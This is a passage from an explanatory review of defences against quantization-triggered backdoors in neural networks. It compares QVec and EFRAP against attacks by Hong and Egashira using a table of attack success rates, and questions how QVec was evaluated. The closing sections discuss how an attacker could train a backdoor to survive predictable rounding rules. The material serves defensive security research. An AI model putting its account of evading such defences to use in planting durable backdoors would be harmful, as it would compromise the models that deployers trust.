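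Yang and colleagues contrast this correction with methods that change the rounding, but it has much the same effect when weights are rounded to the nearest point on an unchanged grid. It multiplies each weight's distance from its nearest grid point by $1+\alpha$, so a weight rounds the other way if its original error was more than $0.5/(1+\alpha)$ steps. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the limit is about 0.38 steps, which reverses the rounding of roughly 23% of evenly spread weights. QVec therefore reverses the rounding only for weights with the largest errors, as Li and colleagues did in their preliminary experiment.

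On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and backdoored with Hong's attack, QVec cut the attack's success rate on the 8-bit model from 98.24% to 0.14%, while accuracy fell from 90.23% to 88.83%. The next table compares QVec with EFRAP on other networks. The QVec results there use the stricter of its two settings, which rejects any correction that lowers accuracy below 98% of its previous value.

| Network, dataset and bits | Hong's attack: no defence | EFRAP | QVec | Egashira's attack: no defence | EFRAP | QVec |
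|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet, 8 | 99.69% | 6.81% | 1.54% | 97.99% | 0.34% | 0.05% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet, 4 | 99.01% | 2.85% | 1.91% | 96.60% | 2.32% | no correction |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10, 8 | 96.68% | 1.32% | 5.21% | 97.31% | 0.50% | 0.21% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10, 4 | 97.88% | 1.47% | 14.30% | 97.34% | 5.42% | 18.20% |
| MobileNetV2, Tiny ImageNet, 8 | 97.48% | 1.83% | 1.53% | 97.95% | 4.21% | 0.23% |
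| MobileNetV2, Tiny ImageNet, 4 | 90.24% | 2.39% | 1.38% | 98.15% | 38.62% | 1.69% |

The backdoor's success rate was lower after QVec than after EFRAP in eight of the twelve comparisons. In one setting, QVec found no correction that preserved enough accuracy, so it left the weights and the backdoor unchanged.

These figures may overstate QVec's effectiveness, because the procedure picks the value of $\alpha$ with the lowest attack success rate among those that preserve accuracy. But Yang and colleagues assume that the defender doesn't know the trigger and therefore couldn't measure that rate. The defender would have to choose $\alpha$ from accuracy alone, and the published results don't show how well that works.

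The test of QVec against an informed attacker is also weak. The attacker planted very large weights to coarsen the grid, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8 bits fell from 90.23% to 61.23% before any defence. QVec then cut the attack's success rate from 91.87% to 7.96%, but nobody would have deployed such an inaccurate model. A more dangerous attacker would train the backdoor to survive QVec's reversals, which are easy to simulate because they depend only on the weights, the grid and $\alpha$, whereas EFRAP's also depend on the defender's images.

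### Would a different rounding rule fix the problem?

The TensorFlow Lite team told Ma and colleagues that the weakness lies in post-training quantization in general, not in its toolkit. Ma's group also informed Facebook's PyTorch team.

Given the later defences, that answer looks too pessimistic about the known attacks. EFRAP still performs post-training quantization, with the same grid and a similar number of images, and changes only the direction of rounding. A deployer wouldn't need a new converter, because once EFRAP has chosen the directions, the deployer could replace each full-precision weight with its chosen grid value, and an ordinary converter with the same scale factors would leave those values unchanged.

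But the team's reply is a sound warning about any fixed rule. If Google replaced nearest rounding with another public, predictable rule, attackers could simulate it during training, as they do with the current one. Li and colleagues showed that this is feasible when their 8-bit backdoor survived the reversal of every weight.

A rounding rule that the attacker can't predict would offer better protection. Random rounding, which Nagel and colleagues tried on a single layer, would break up aligned errors much as noise does. However, Hong's backdoor survived random noise, so it might survive random rounding too. Learning the rounding directions from the deployer's own images, as EFRAP does, is better supported by evidence, but it takes longer than a single function call and hasn't been tested against an attacker who has the resources to simulate it fully.
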